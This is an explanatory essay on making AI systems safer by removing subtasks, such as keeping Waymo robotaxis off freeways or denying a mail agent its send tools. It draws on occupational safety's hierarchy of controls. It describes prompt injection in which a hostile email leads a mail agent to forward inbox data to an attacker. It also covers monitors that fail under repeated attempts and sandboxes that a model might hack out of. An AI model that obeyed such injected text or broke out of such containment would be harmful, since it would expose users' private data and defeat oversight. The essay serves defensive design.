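# Removing Hard Subtasks from Deployed AI Systems as a Safety Strategy

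## What it means to remove a subtask

Removal means taking away part of an AI system's work to make the system safer. It is needed when a system does most of a job well but one part badly. A driverless taxi may handle city streets but drive into roadworks on a freeway. An office assistant may summarise a mailbox reliably, but if it can also send mail, it can send the wrong thing to the wrong person. Driving on a freeway and sending an email are subtasks, which are separable parts of a job that each have their own ways of failing.

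When a system performs a subtask poorly, its developer has four options. The developer can improve the system until it performs the subtask well. It can guard the subtask, letting the system keep performing it but adding something that catches failures or limits the damage. It can hand the subtask over to a person or another system. Or it can remove the subtask, which means changing the product so that the system no longer performs it at all. Occupational safety specialists rank eliminating a danger above containing it, which is a reason to favor removal, but customers then lose part of what they were using.

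A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a closed lane with a road crew working in it. Exposure is how often a system encounters the hazard, counted in units such as trips or messages. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses the standard view of risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe. For a single subtask, risk is roughly the exposure, times the chance of failure at each encounter, times the harm each failure causes. Improvement lowers the chance of failure. A guard reduces the harm or stops some failures before they cause any. A handover replaces the system's chance of failure with someone else's. Removal cuts the system's exposure in that subtask to zero but doesn't change its chance of failure at each encounter.

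### Driverless cars and AI agents

An automated driving system is hardware and software that together can do all of the driving for a sustained period. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, sells rides in cars with such a system. The cars operate inside mapped service areas, on the roads and in the conditions for which Waymo designed the system (the operational design domain). When the software cannot resolve a situation, the car can send a request to remote assistance, whose staff answer the car's questions without steering it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 of these staff are on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 cars. They do not watch the cars continuously, and the driving system can reject their advice. Someone who brakes or steers a car remotely in real time is a "remote driver", a role that the California Department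 of Motor Vehicles defines separately in *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*.

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through software tools, over several steps, with little human direction. Reid and colleagues describe a loop in which the model plans a step, the software around it carries the step out, and the result goes back to the model. A tool is a function that the model can call by name. Anthropic's *Gmail*, the page for the connector between its Claude models and Google's mail service, lists get_message, create_draft, send_message, reply and forward as separate tools, and about a dozen others. Permissions separately determine what the mail service will let the agent's login do, whatever tools the developer has supplied.

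The main worry with mail agents is prompt injection, in which an AI agent wrongly treats text in a web page, email or file as an instruction. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, guidance from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software vulnerabilities, gives the example of a developer who wants an assistant that summarises incoming mail. The developer picks a ready-made tool that can also send mail, which summarising doesn't require. An attacker then emails the user, and the model follows the instructions in the email, searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker.

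### The four responses in practice

In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly entered freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, describes four responses. Waymo improved the software's recognition of construction zones and gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards. It added a guard that slows the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. It made more remote assistance available for cars that have entered one. It also restricted freeway driving until the fixes were ready.

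These measures differ in how much they depend on detecting the construction zone. Waymo said the May incidents occurred because the software put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. If the software failed to recognise the zone, slowing down on detection helps only to the extent that detection has since improved. Remote assistance has a similar limitation, because the car usually initiates the request and is unlikely to do so if its software has not registered the closure. Removing freeway driving requires no detection, since a car whose route contains no freeway never reaches a freeway construction zone.

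Handover can also add risks. In 2026, Senator Markey's office investigated remote assistance at seven companies. It reported that all seven claimed their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, but that a National Transportation Safety Board investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on this.

For the mail agent, improvement means training the model to distinguish its user's instructions from a stranger's text. Guards are easy to add. OWASP suggests limiting how many messages the agent can send in a given time, which would reduce the scale of an attack but not prevent it. Anthropic uses an approval prompt. By default, Claude asks the user before it sends, replies to or forwards anything, except in a setting called Auto mode. In a handover, the agent writes a draft, and the user reads it and presses "send". For removal, the developer gives the agent a tool that can only read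 mail and, as a second barrier, a login with read-only permission.

An approval prompt and a draft both let a person see the message before it is sent, but a user who tires of approval prompts can turn them off by granting blanket permission. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* describes a journalist's test of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which asked for permission before running potentially harmful commands. The requests were often hard to understand and soon became annoying, so the journalist began granting blanket permission for many common commands. An agent that can only draft doesn't give the user that option. Strictly, limiting the agent to drafts is a removal for the agent but a handover for the product, because the mail still gets sent and a person now sends it.

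Anthropic's documentation describes its email connector both with and without the ability to send. On one page, Anthropic calls the connector read-only and states that Claude cannot create, send or modify emails. Other pages list sending among its abilities. Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* reported the ability as new, so the read-only page presumably describes the earlier product.

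### Where to cut

The subtasks into which a job is usually divided are not always ones that a developer can remove. SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the standard from which regulators take much of their vocabulary, divides driving into six "subtasks": steering; speeding up and slowing down; monitoring the surroundings for objects and events; responding to them; planning manoeuvres; and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. A developer cannot remove any of the six from a driverless car, because they run together throughout every trip and an automated driving system must by definition perform them all.

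For removal, the useful way to divide driving is by situation, such as freeways, night, heavy rain or a particular neighbourhood. This is possible because the same standard treats choosing destinations and waypoints as a "strategic" function, outside the driving task. An operator can therefore keep cars off freeways by changing their routes, without changing how they drive, and the rest of the service continues. Before the latest suspension, Waymo had opened freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, and it was already selling rides without them in the other eight.

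Noticing roadworks is different because it belongs to monitoring and response, and road crews put out cones on city streets too. A route planner can reliably avoid only what is on its map, which includes freeway ramps but may not include cones that a crew set down an hour ago. Developers can use routing to avoid closures that road authorities announce in advance, but the car has to detect the rest itself. The recall filing does mention operational changes to identify pre-planned construction zones.

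The mail agent's task divides in much the same way. Sending is a function call, so ordinary software can block it every time. Blocking only harmful messages requires a person or program to judge each one. Following an instruction hidden in an email can't be separated from reading email, because the model receives both the user's request and the stranger's message as text. Without the sending tools, a hostile email still reaches the model and may still distort the summary the user reads, but it can no longer make the agent send the contents of the inbox to a stranger. In both examples, removing the subtask takes away an opportunity for failure but doesn't fix the underlying weakness.

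The developer decides how narrowly to define the subtask it removes. Waymo could stop driving on all freeways, on freeways in one city, or only on stretches with announced closures. A narrower removal preserves more of the service but depends on better information about where the subtask begins. A broad removal can also fail if the developer misses part of the subtask. Deleting send_message would not stop Claude from sending Gmail, because reply and forward also send mail. The developer would also want to check what the create_filter tool allows, since Gmail's filters can forward messages automatically. OWASP warns against open-ended tools for this reason. An agent that can run any command on a computer may have several ways to send an email, none of them labelled as such.

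### Refusals, warnings and withdrawals

Training a model to refuse a subtask leaves the tool connected, though people sometimes describe refusals as if the developer had taken the ability away. If a developer trains an agent never to forward mail at a stranger's request, the forwarding function still works, and the mailbox's safety depends on how the model responds to each new message, including messages from people trying to get around the training. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre calls language models "inherently confusable" and expects some risk of prompt injection to remain whatever product a company buys. It recommends safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do. In its Android Developers guidance, *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google tells app makers more bluntly not to expose the ability to send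 email to a model that does not need it.

Removal then depends on the software that enforces it. Understanding AI argues for such limits, noting that Claude Code could reach only the files in its working directory, so it could not access the journalist's email however badly it behaved. A commenter on the article objected that a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) holds only until an AI can hack its way out. This objection is sound, and it becomes stronger as models get better at hacking. But it applies less to an agent with a read-only login, which would have to defeat the mail service's own security to send a message, than to one whose only barrier is the program running it.

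A warning changes even less than a refusal does, because it leaves the product as it was and relies on the user to follow it. Tom's Guide, for example, sensibly advised readers to have Claude ask for approval before sending each email. On Anthropic's team and business plans, account owners decide whether members may let such actions run without approval, so the precaution can lapse without any change to the software.

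Removing a subtask stops short of withdrawing the whole product. In November 2026, after California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, the company suspended freeway rides for customers everywhere but kept its city-street service running, as ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reported. The state had given itself the power to impose such partial measures only that spring. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather that the department may impose when public safety requires it. Only some of these limits remove a subtask. A ban on certain roads does, but a speed limit is a guard, and a smaller fleet reduces exposure to every hazard while each car keeps doing the same job.

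Sometimes withdrawal is the right answer. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the British agency's view that a system may not be a good use for a language model if its security cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Whether a cut counts as removal or withdrawal depends on the business. A robotaxi company can give up freeways and still have a taxi service, but a company that hauls freight between cities would have very little left.

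The value of removing a subtask depends partly on whether it lowers total risk, not just the risk from one system doing one thing. A passenger who cannot take a robotaxi on the freeway may still travel to the airport by city streets, which have more junctions and pedestrians, or ride with a human driver. An office worker whose agent cannot send email may copy the agent's text into a message without reading it.

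It also matters whether the risk returns later, because developers seldom mean a removal to be permanent. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June 2026, with new software, but had stopped carrying passengers on freeways again by mid-November, after three of its cars drove into another construction zone. Anthropic later allowed its connector to send mail, with an approval prompt before sending. Removing a subtask until the system can do it well spares people harm in the meantime. But if the developer restores it because customers want it, with the weakness still there, they face much the same risk later, possibly on a larger scale.

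## Removal in the hierarchy of controls

Factory managers and chemical engineers had to choose between removing a hazard and containing it long before AI developers did. They usually follow the hierarchy of controls, a ranking of safety measures that starts with eliminating the hazard and ends with protective equipment such as gloves and helmets.

### Five levels, or three steps

NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, a guide from the US institute for occupational safety, gives five levels in order of general effectiveness:

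1. Elimination takes the hazard away at its source. A workshop changes its process so that nobody uses a toxic chemical any more.
2. Substitution swaps the source for something safer. A printing firm replaces solvent-based inks with plant-based ones.
3. Engineering controls keep the hazard away from the worker, as ventilation does with fumes.
4. Administrative controls change how people work. A manager rotates jobs so that each worker spends less time near the hazard.
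5. Personal protective equipment, such as a respirator, protects a worker who is still exposed.

According to NIOSH, the top three levels work without much human involvement, while the bottom two take continuing effort from workers and their supervisors. Employers often combine levels. The Canadian occupational safety centre CCOHS's *Hazard and Risk* applies the levels to winter driving for work. Staying off the road in extreme weather is elimination, taking public transport is substitution, winter tyres are an engineering control and driver training is an administrative control. By this classification, a robotaxi company that suspends service during a snowstorm is eliminating a hazard.

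An employer can eliminate a task as well as a substance. *The Hierarchy of Controls as an Approach to Visualize the Impact of Occupational Safety and Health Coordination* describes elimination as designing tasks or processes out of the work, which is very close to removing a subtask. Safety+Health's *The Hierarchy of Controls* gives the example of a hazardous substance splashing a chemical plant operator taking a sample. The investigators look into training, protective equipment and the sampling station. The article also considers whether the operator needed to take the sample at all. Dennis Hendershot of the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, told the magazine that people tend to assume they must keep doing what they have been doing, and then ask which safety procedures they have.

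Machine builders use a shorter order, from the international standard ISO 12100. The designer starts with inherently safe design, then adds safeguards such as guards and protective devices, and finally provides information for use (warnings, signs and manuals). Training and protective equipment are left to whoever uses the machine. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010) defines inherently safe design as a change to the machine itself that eliminates a hazard or reduces its risk without guards or protective devices. This step is broader than NIOSH's top level, because a machine that still has the hazard in a milder form can qualify. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2003), which was later merged into the 2010 edition without technical change, explains that protection built into the machine is likely to keep working, whereas guards can fail and people can defeat them or ignore instructions.

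### Inherently safer design

Chemical engineers have their own version, which began with Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at Imperial Chemical Industries. In 1977, three years after an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people, Kletz gave a lecture called "What you don't have, can't leak", which he published in 1978. *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), a National Research Council study for US accident investigators, recounts his argument. Companies kept large stocks of flammable and toxic materials, often at high temperature and pressure, and then added systems to manage the danger. Kletz thought they should first ask whether they needed the stocks and the pressure.

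This became inherently safer design, the practice of avoiding a hazard instead of containing it. It has four methods, which Kletz called intensification, substitution, attenuation and limitation of effects. Chemical Processing's *Use Elegant Design to Bolster Inherent Safety* credits the Center for Chemical Process Safety with the plainer names that engineers use today:

- Minimise: keep as little of the hazardous material as the process allows.
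- Substitute: use something less hazardous, such as water in place of a flammable solvent.
- Moderate: use the material in a milder form or under milder conditions, for instance diluted or refrigerated.
- Simplify: leave out unnecessary complexity, so that there are fewer ways to make a mistake.

Removing a subtask is the extreme case of minimising, since the system then does none of it. The other methods also have AI counterparts. Capping a robotaxi's speed moderates the hazard, and replacing an agent's open command line with three narrow tools simplifies the agent.

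Where engineers can't avoid a hazard, they choose among passive, active and procedural controls. A dike around a storage tank is passive, because it holds a spill without anything having to operate. A sprinkler is active, because it has to detect a fire and respond. A procedural control might be an operator who watches the level in a tank and shuts off the feed. NIOSH puts the dike and the sprinkler on the same level of its hierarchy, but the difference between them matters for AI.

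### Why elimination comes first

The argument for putting elimination at the top of the hierarchy rests on three premises, each partly true: elimination needs no continuing vigilance, cannot fail when needed, and covers failures nobody foresaw.

Eliminating a hazard greatly reduces the need for vigilance. A respirator protects only a worker who wears it properly on every shift, whereas nobody has to be careful around a chemical that the company no longer buys. But somebody still has to stop the chemical from coming back. The Center for Chemical Process Safety calls a process inherently safer only if the reduction in hazard is "permanent and inseparable" from it. Software rarely meets that standard. A developer can restore a deleted tool with a small configuration change, and Anthropic's mail connector did gain the ability to send. The reasons for a removal can also be forgotten. The National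 Research Council found that attention to inherent safety at Bayer depended on what the person leading each hazard analysis happened to know, and it warned that such principles can be lost from corporate memory. After a tool is removed, people need to be vigilant only when they change the product, not at every encounter with the hazard, but they do need to know why the tool is missing.

A safeguard fails on demand if it doesn't work when it is needed. Suppose a monitor stops 99 of every 100 harmful messages that a mail agent tries to send, and that its misses are independent. An attacker who can make the agent try 100 times then has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of getting at least one message through. An agent that cannot send mail does not depend on a monitor to stop such messages.

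This premise holds completely for a chemical that isn't on the site. It holds less well for software, because the removal depends on other software, such as the mail service's login checks or a robotaxi's route planner. Such a removal is more like building a dike around a tank than emptying it. Some chemical engineers consider a reactor inherently safer if it is strong enough to hold a runaway reaction, while others call that strength a passive control because the pressure hazard remains. Likewise, deleting a mail agent's sending tool eliminates the hazard if the hazard is defined as sending mail, but only contains it if the hazard is defined as a model that strangers can manipulate.

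The remaining premise concerns accidents that nobody foresaw. In 2008 an explosion at Bayer's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, killed two employees. The plant also stored methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed close to 3,800 people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. The explosion did not involve the gas, but debris struck the shield around a storage tank. Investigators concluded that debris on a different path could have damaged a vent pipe and released the gas. A designer could easily fail to plan for that, but would not have needed to if the tank had been empty.

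According to the National Research Council, every kind of control can make the worst accident less likely, but inherently safer design can also limit how bad it gets, even if the entire stock escapes in the worst possible weather. This is the best reason to apply the ranking to AI agents, since nobody can list every way a language model might go wrong. But removal protects only against the hazard the developer removed, and one overlooked "forward" tool would undo that protection.

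### Evidence from workplaces

Researchers have tested parts of the ranking. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies. Sixteen were randomised trials, 30 compared injuries before and after a change with those in a control group, and 54 followed injuries over time. The review concluded that engineering controls prevent more injuries than other approaches, especially when workers don't have to decide whether to use them.

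Some of their pooled results appear below as odds ratios, which are the odds of injury with the measure divided by the odds without it. A ratio below 1 means fewer injuries.

| Measure | Follow-up | Study design | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering controls | Up to 1 year | Controlled before-and-after | 0.28 (0.10–0.75) |
| Engineering controls | Up to 1 year | Randomised trial | 0.72 (0.29–1.83) |
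| Teaching | Up to 1 year | Controlled before-and-after | 0.90 (0.56–1.46) |
| Counselling | 1 to 3 years | Randomised trial | 0.52 (0.29–0.93) |
| Enforcement of safety law | Over 3 years | Controlled before-and-after | 0.96 (0.93–0.98) |

The impressive figure of 0.28 comes from the weaker study design, and the studies behind it differed considerably. The randomised trial's result is compatible with anything from a large fall in injuries to a large rise. Counselling, which tries to change individual workers, did better than its place in the hierarchy would suggest, although the evidence comes from very few studies. The reviewers found only two studies of administrative controls and could not estimate an effect.

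There is decent evidence that safety measures work better when they don't depend on people's choices. The clearest comes from needlestick injuries in hospitals, where safer equipment left staff with fewer decisions to make. There is much less evidence for the top of the ranking, because Dyreborg and colleagues counted elimination and substitution as engineering controls and reported no separate result for either. The claim that elimination works better than a good guard therefore rests on reasoning. Their review also covers only studies of worker injuries found by July 2015, and no trial supports applying its findings to AI agents.

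Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, doubt that the ranking suits healthcare. They classified 42 safety measures that teams in four British hospitals had planned. Thirty-five were administrative, six were engineering controls, one was a substitution and none was an elimination. These counts show what hospital staff thought they could do, but the researchers did not compare outcomes by level. They argue that it makes little sense to call all training weak, because "training" can mean a lecture or a realistic team exercise. In their view, how well a measure fits its hazard and how well staff carry it out matter more than its rank.

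That criticism is fair for the lower levels, where a well-run check can easily work better than a badly chosen barrier. It applies less to elimination, which leaves people much less to do badly. Hospitals also have few chances to eliminate anything, because they cannot stop giving patients medicine, whereas the developer of a mail assistant can decide that it will never send mail.

### When the hazard moves

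Removal can move a hazard somewhere else or create a new one. Keeping a smaller stock of a chemical lowers the risk at a plant, but it may require more deliveries, which raise the risk along the delivery route. The National Research Council points out that emergency services near a chemical plant have probably prepared for a release, while those along the route are likely to have fewer resources.

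The Council's committee examined this kind of trade-off at the Bayer plant, where it compared four options:

- Bayer could keep the existing process.
- It could make its pesticides without methyl isocyanate. No worker could then inhale the gas, but for one of the pesticides, aldicarb, the product might be less pure and expose workers to more hazardous dust.
- It could make the gas and use it up immediately, so that there was nothing to store. A plant in Texas already worked this way. At Institute it would have ended the risk of a catastrophic release into the community, at the price of a major redesign and, again, a less pure product.
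- It could store less of the gas and rearrange the equipment to reduce the risk of moving it around the site.

No option was best in every category. The process the owners had chosen was worse for the neighbours because it kept more of the gas on site, but better for local rivers and streams because it produced less wastewater.

One option can be clearly better even when the harms are hard to compare. A release on the scale of Bhopal and a quantity of dirty water are very different harms, and someone has to decide how much each should count. The committee suggested multi-attribute utility theory, in which the people deciding score each option on each kind of cost and benefit, weight the scores by importance and add them up. People may disagree about the weights. A plant's owner may accept a small risk of a spill to avoid a much larger risk of fire, and the people living next door may not.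 The method doesn't determine the right weights, but it requires the people deciding to state theirs. Bayer never had to choose. Residents sued, and in March 2011 the company announced that it would not restart production of the gas.

Elimination is still the option to consider first, but a developer can call a design "inherently safer" only with respect to a particular hazard. The other hazards need checking separately.

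NIOSH advises employers to compare a substitute's risks with the original ones before adopting it, including how it might combine with other substances in the workplace. CCOHS gives the example of steam cleaning, which eliminates a solvent but introduces burn and heat-stress hazards. The same comparison applies when an AI developer switches to a weaker model, which may be less able to carry out a complicated attack but may also be easier to mislead with a hostile email.

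NIOSH also warns that elimination and substitution can be the hardest measures to introduce into an existing process, although they may be the simplest and cheapest while the process is still being designed. According to the National Research Council, one reason is that customers of an existing product have already made commitments that depend on it. This is probably the main difficulty in software. Deleting an agent's email tool takes minutes, but a company that has built its invoicing system around that tool will have to rebuild the system, so it is much easier to leave the tool out of the first version.

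### Sorting AI measures

The levels don't translate neatly to AI, and it is easy to stretch the analogy until every measure sounds like elimination. Most measures can be classified by asking whether the harm could still follow if the model gave the worst output available to it. This test adapts the National Research Council's upper bound to software, replacing the escape of the entire stock with the model's worst output.

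The test needs a specific harm. In the table, an agent that reads a user's mail sends private information from it to a stranger.

| Measure | Could the harm still follow? | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted sending tools | No, if no remaining tool can send information out | Elimination |
| Weaker model | Yes, if it can still use the sending tool | Substitution |
| Read-only login | Only if the mail service's own security fails or another tool can send information out | Engineering |
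| Sandbox with no network connection | Only if the model breaks out | Engineering |
| Limit on messages per hour | Yes, up to the limit | Engineering |
| Approval prompt | Yes, if the user approves the message | Administrative, enforced by software |
| Refusal training | Yes | Administrative, by analogy with training staff |
| Usage policy | Yes | Administrative |

Some of these placements are debatable. Where the weaker model belongs depends on the harm. Almost any model that can call a sending tool can leak a mailbox, but if the harm is a sophisticated cyberattack, a weak model may be unable to produce any output that would cause it. Substitution would then pass the test, but the developer would need good evidence that the model lacks the ability, not just that nobody has found the right prompt yet.

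An approval prompt combines an engineering control with an administrative one. It works like prescribing software that holds back a prescription until a pharmacist has checked it, which Liberati and colleagues counted as an engineering control. The software reliably stops and waits, but whether a harmful message then goes out depends on a person's attention, and this reliance on attention is the usual weakness of administrative controls.

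Refusal training could also be called substitution, since the developer replaces a model with a safer one. That seems reasonable for ordinary mistakes, but it is less convincing when an attacker is looking for the one message that gets past the training, and the test deliberately assumes that the attacker has found it. Protective equipment has no close counterpart in the table. The people who need protecting are those whose information is in the mailbox, and they may not know that the agent exists.

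A measure's place in the hierarchy doesn't determine how much harm it prevents. Deleting an agent's sending tool achieves little if the agent can still run any command, so the test of whether safety depends on the model behaving well has to cover everything the agent can do, not one measure at a time. The test also doesn't account for how likely a measure is to fail. Refusal training that fails once in ten million messages could prevent more harm than a sandbox with an obvious hole in it. The test is still useful when nobody can say how often the model will misbehave.

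A restriction on robotaxis can pass the test for only a narrow hazard. Keeping the car off freeways rules out a collision with a freeway road crew, but the car can still steer into someone, the worst output of a driving system, on any city street. For traffic injuries in general, only withdrawing the car would pass.

### Varshney's mapping and the EU AI Act

Researchers were applying safety engineering to machine learning well before AI agents existed. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), Kush Varshney of IBM proposed machine learning equivalents of four engineering strategies. For inherently safe design, Varshney suggested models that people can interpret, and models that rely on causes instead of coincidences in the data. For safety reserves, such as building a bridge stronger than it needs to be, the equivalent was training objectives that account for more than average accuracy.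 For "safe fail", it was a model that makes no prediction when its confidence is low and leaves the case to a person. Procedural safeguards included software design that helps users avoid mistakes.

Varshney was writing about systems that make predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. In the 2016 mapping, inherent safety depends on how the model reaches its answer. For an agent that can send mail or run commands, what the system can do with the answer matters at least as much, but the mapping has no separate category for removing an action. Declining uncertain cases comes closest, but the model decides case by case whether to decline, so it would fail the worst-output test.

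Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act puts a similar order into law for systems that the act classes as high-risk. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as is technically feasible. Where appropriate, they must then add measures to mitigate and control the risks they cannot eliminate. They must also give information to the organisations that use the system and, where appropriate, train them. These are essentially ISO 12100's three steps. As in that standard, the first step covers both elimination and reduction, so a provider that trains its model to make fewer mistakes may satisfy it without removing anything.

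The article does not apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reported that a 2026 amendment postponed the duties for standalone high-risk systems, in areas such as hiring and policing, by 16 months to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the date is August 2028. The amendment did not change the risk-management duties. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the EU merely delayed the demands on high-risk systems rather than lightening them. Even when the article takes effect, it will have little direct bearing on mail assistants or robotaxis, because an ordinary mail assistant is not in a high-risk category and the act leaves road vehicles mostly to the EU's separate rules on vehicle approval.

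## Boundaries that a system can recognise and obey

Deleting a mail agent's sending tools removes its ability to send mail for every user and in every situation, but restrictions on self-driving cars are usually partial. A car might be barred from freeways or from driving during floods, so someone has to define the limit and a mechanism has to keep the car within it.

### The operational design domain

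Developers of driverless cars write such limits down as an operational design domain. SAE International's standard J3016 defines this as the conditions under which a driving system or feature is "specifically designed to function". The full definition, as quoted by the car-industry standards body ASAM, includes limits on surroundings, geography and time of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent.

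Standardland's *ODD* gives two examples. One is a feature that drives only on controlled-access freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks. The other is a driverless vehicle that stays inside a mapped area, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. The domain also determines what the developer has to test. A shuttle on fixed urban routes has to cope with pedestrians and cyclists, while a system for dry, divided motorways needs a different set of scenarios.

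Guidance from the University of York calls for evidence that the vehicle operates safely within its stated conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a driver or by putting itself into a "minimum risk condition". A developer that cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within those conditions may have to restrict them further, which removes a subtask at the design stage, before any customer has used it.

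An operational design domain only describes the conditions a car was designed for, so a car outside its domain keeps driving unless something stops it.

### Khlaaf's proposal for general AI systems

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposed that assessors of any AI system should start from an operational design domain. The security firm Trail of Bits issued the paper in March 2023, so its examples are models such as GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion. It did not appear on a preprint server until June 2026.

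Khlaaf's argument starts from how engineers assess risk. They list hazards, whose likelihood and severity depend on what people use the system for. An invented fact is harmless in a short story but could kill someone in a prescription. A general-purpose model has so many possible uses that nobody can list all its hazards, so Khlaaf calls evaluating its risk "intractable". She would assess each intended use separately, much as aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design under specific requirements rather than vehicles in general.

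The proposal includes a taxonomy with five categories. Assessors have to consider all of them, even where they see no risk:

- **Application:** the field in which people use the system, such as law, health or manufacturing.
- **Users and agents:** everyone involved, from end users to the people whose data the developer collected. Khlaaf lists nine roles for a "human in the loop", because developers often say that a person oversees the system without saying what that person does.
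- **Vector:** the parts of the system through which harm can arise or spread, such as sensors, training data or the user interface.
- **Protected characteristics:** age, disability, religion and others, because most of the harms fall disproportionately on protected groups.
- **Assets:** what the organisation could lose, including data, computing power and money.

Khlaaf argues that safety engineers assess products one use at a time and have never started by evaluating a product for every conceivable task. This is a reply to companies selling general assistants, which could object that assessing one use at a time would never end. Khlaaf's argument seems right, and removing subtasks depends on this way of working, because nobody can say what a developer has taken out of a system unless someone has written down what the system is for.

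The taxonomy is better at finding hazards than at marking where a system should stop. Protected characteristics and assets describe who or what might be harmed, and a model cannot be "outside" them in the way a car can be outside a mapped area. Even the application category has unclear boundaries. If a company excludes health from what its office assistant may do, and an employee asks for a summary of an email from a doctor, reasonable people could disagree about whether the assistant should answer. Khlaaf's method shortens the list of hazards but leaves estimating their likelihood to later research, since a model's design determines how it learns and not what it learns.

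### What a boundary needs

A scope restriction removes a subtask only if four conditions hold:

- Someone can state the boundary precisely enough for different people to agree which side a case falls on.
- The system, or something watching over it, can detect the boundary before the system crosses it.
- Something other than the system's own judgement enforces the boundary.
- There is a safe way out when the system crosses it anyway.

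York's guidance already calls for detection and a safe exit. Independent enforcement matters because developers remove subtasks that a system handles badly, and the system may also be bad at recognising when it faces one. A restriction that fails one of the conditions can still prevent some harm, but it works more like a guard or a warning.

Keeping robotaxis off freeways meets the conditions fairly easily, since a route planner can enforce the limit from a map and a car that strays onto a freeway can leave at the next exit. Construction zones are harder because they move, and floods are even harder.

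### Detecting a flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car drove on at reduced speed. Claims Journal reports that this happened in San Antonio, Texas, where the water swept the car into a creek. Waymo recalled the driving system on 3,791 vehicles because the system might slow down but not stop for such water on faster roads.

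The sensors had worked here, but the software failed to respond correctly. Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the recall, and NHTSA told the company to send an amended report describing one. From the day of the incident, Waymo had used weather-related controls and map changes to stop the cars from operating at times and in places with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads.

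The interim remedy changed the boundary from floodwater itself to the conditions that make flooding likely. Waymo can therefore keep a car away from a risky road without relying on how the car responds to a flood, but a weather warning helps only if it arrives before the road floods.

On 20 May, a month after the San Antonio incident, another empty Waymo car drove into a flooded street and got stuck, this time during storms in Atlanta. The National Weather Service had not yet issued a flash-flood alert. Waymo monitors those alerts, but it told AJC, Atlanta's main newspaper, that they are "just one of the inputs". No weather control could catch a flood that weather didn't cause, such as one from a burst water main, and Waymo did not answer when AJC asked how a car would respond to one.

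One of the newspaper's videographers, Rachael Knudsen, was riding in a Waymo that day. A trip that normally takes 20 minutes took two and a half hours, and the car got stuck three times. By her account, it entered one flooded street at normal speed. If so, the car's detection also failed, or at least did not slow it down. The recall filing describes a different fault, in which the car detected the water and slowed.

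A forecast can give hours of warning, but it covers a whole district and gives little information about a particular underpass. A car's sensors can pick out the flooded underpass, but only when the car is nearly there. At 40 mph a car covers about 18 metres a second and needs roughly 50 metres to brake gently to a stop. A camera also shows the water's surface but not its depth. Waymo can miss fewer floods by acting on weaker warnings, but it would then cancel more trips on days when the streets stay dry.

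In practice, Waymo has often fallen back on a much broader boundary. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reported that it had suspended service in six US cities by 25 May. On 23 November it stopped its whole San Francisco Bay Area service from 4 a.m., before a forecast storm. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) attributes the pause to severe rain forecasts, the year's highest tides and official advice to avoid nonessential travel. A boundary like this is easy to detect in time because tide tables and storm forecasts come out well ahead, and nobody has to work out which street will flood. But Waymo gives up every ride in the region, including those that would have been safe.

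### Autopilot's limits on paper

Tesla's Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. In 2016 a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged hit a truck in Florida on a divided road with occasional junctions, killing the driver. Tesla had warned owners not to use Autopilot on such roads, but investigators found that the software still allowed automated steering there at up to 90 mph, according to BloombergNEF.

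The National Transportation Safety Board, which can recommend changes but cannot order them, concluded that Autopilot's design had contributed to the crash. Consumer Reports quotes the board's complaint that Tesla let the driver use the system "outside of the environment for which it was designed". In 2017 the board asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to build in safeguards that would limit such systems to the conditions they were meant for. Traffic Technology Today lists the others as Audi, BMW, Infiniti, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo.

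Autopilot's boundary was clear enough to print in a manual. It was also detectable, because a digital map shows which roads are freeways and which have junctions. But the software did not enforce it. The software already capped the speed at which it would steer, so Tesla could evidently block its use in some conditions.

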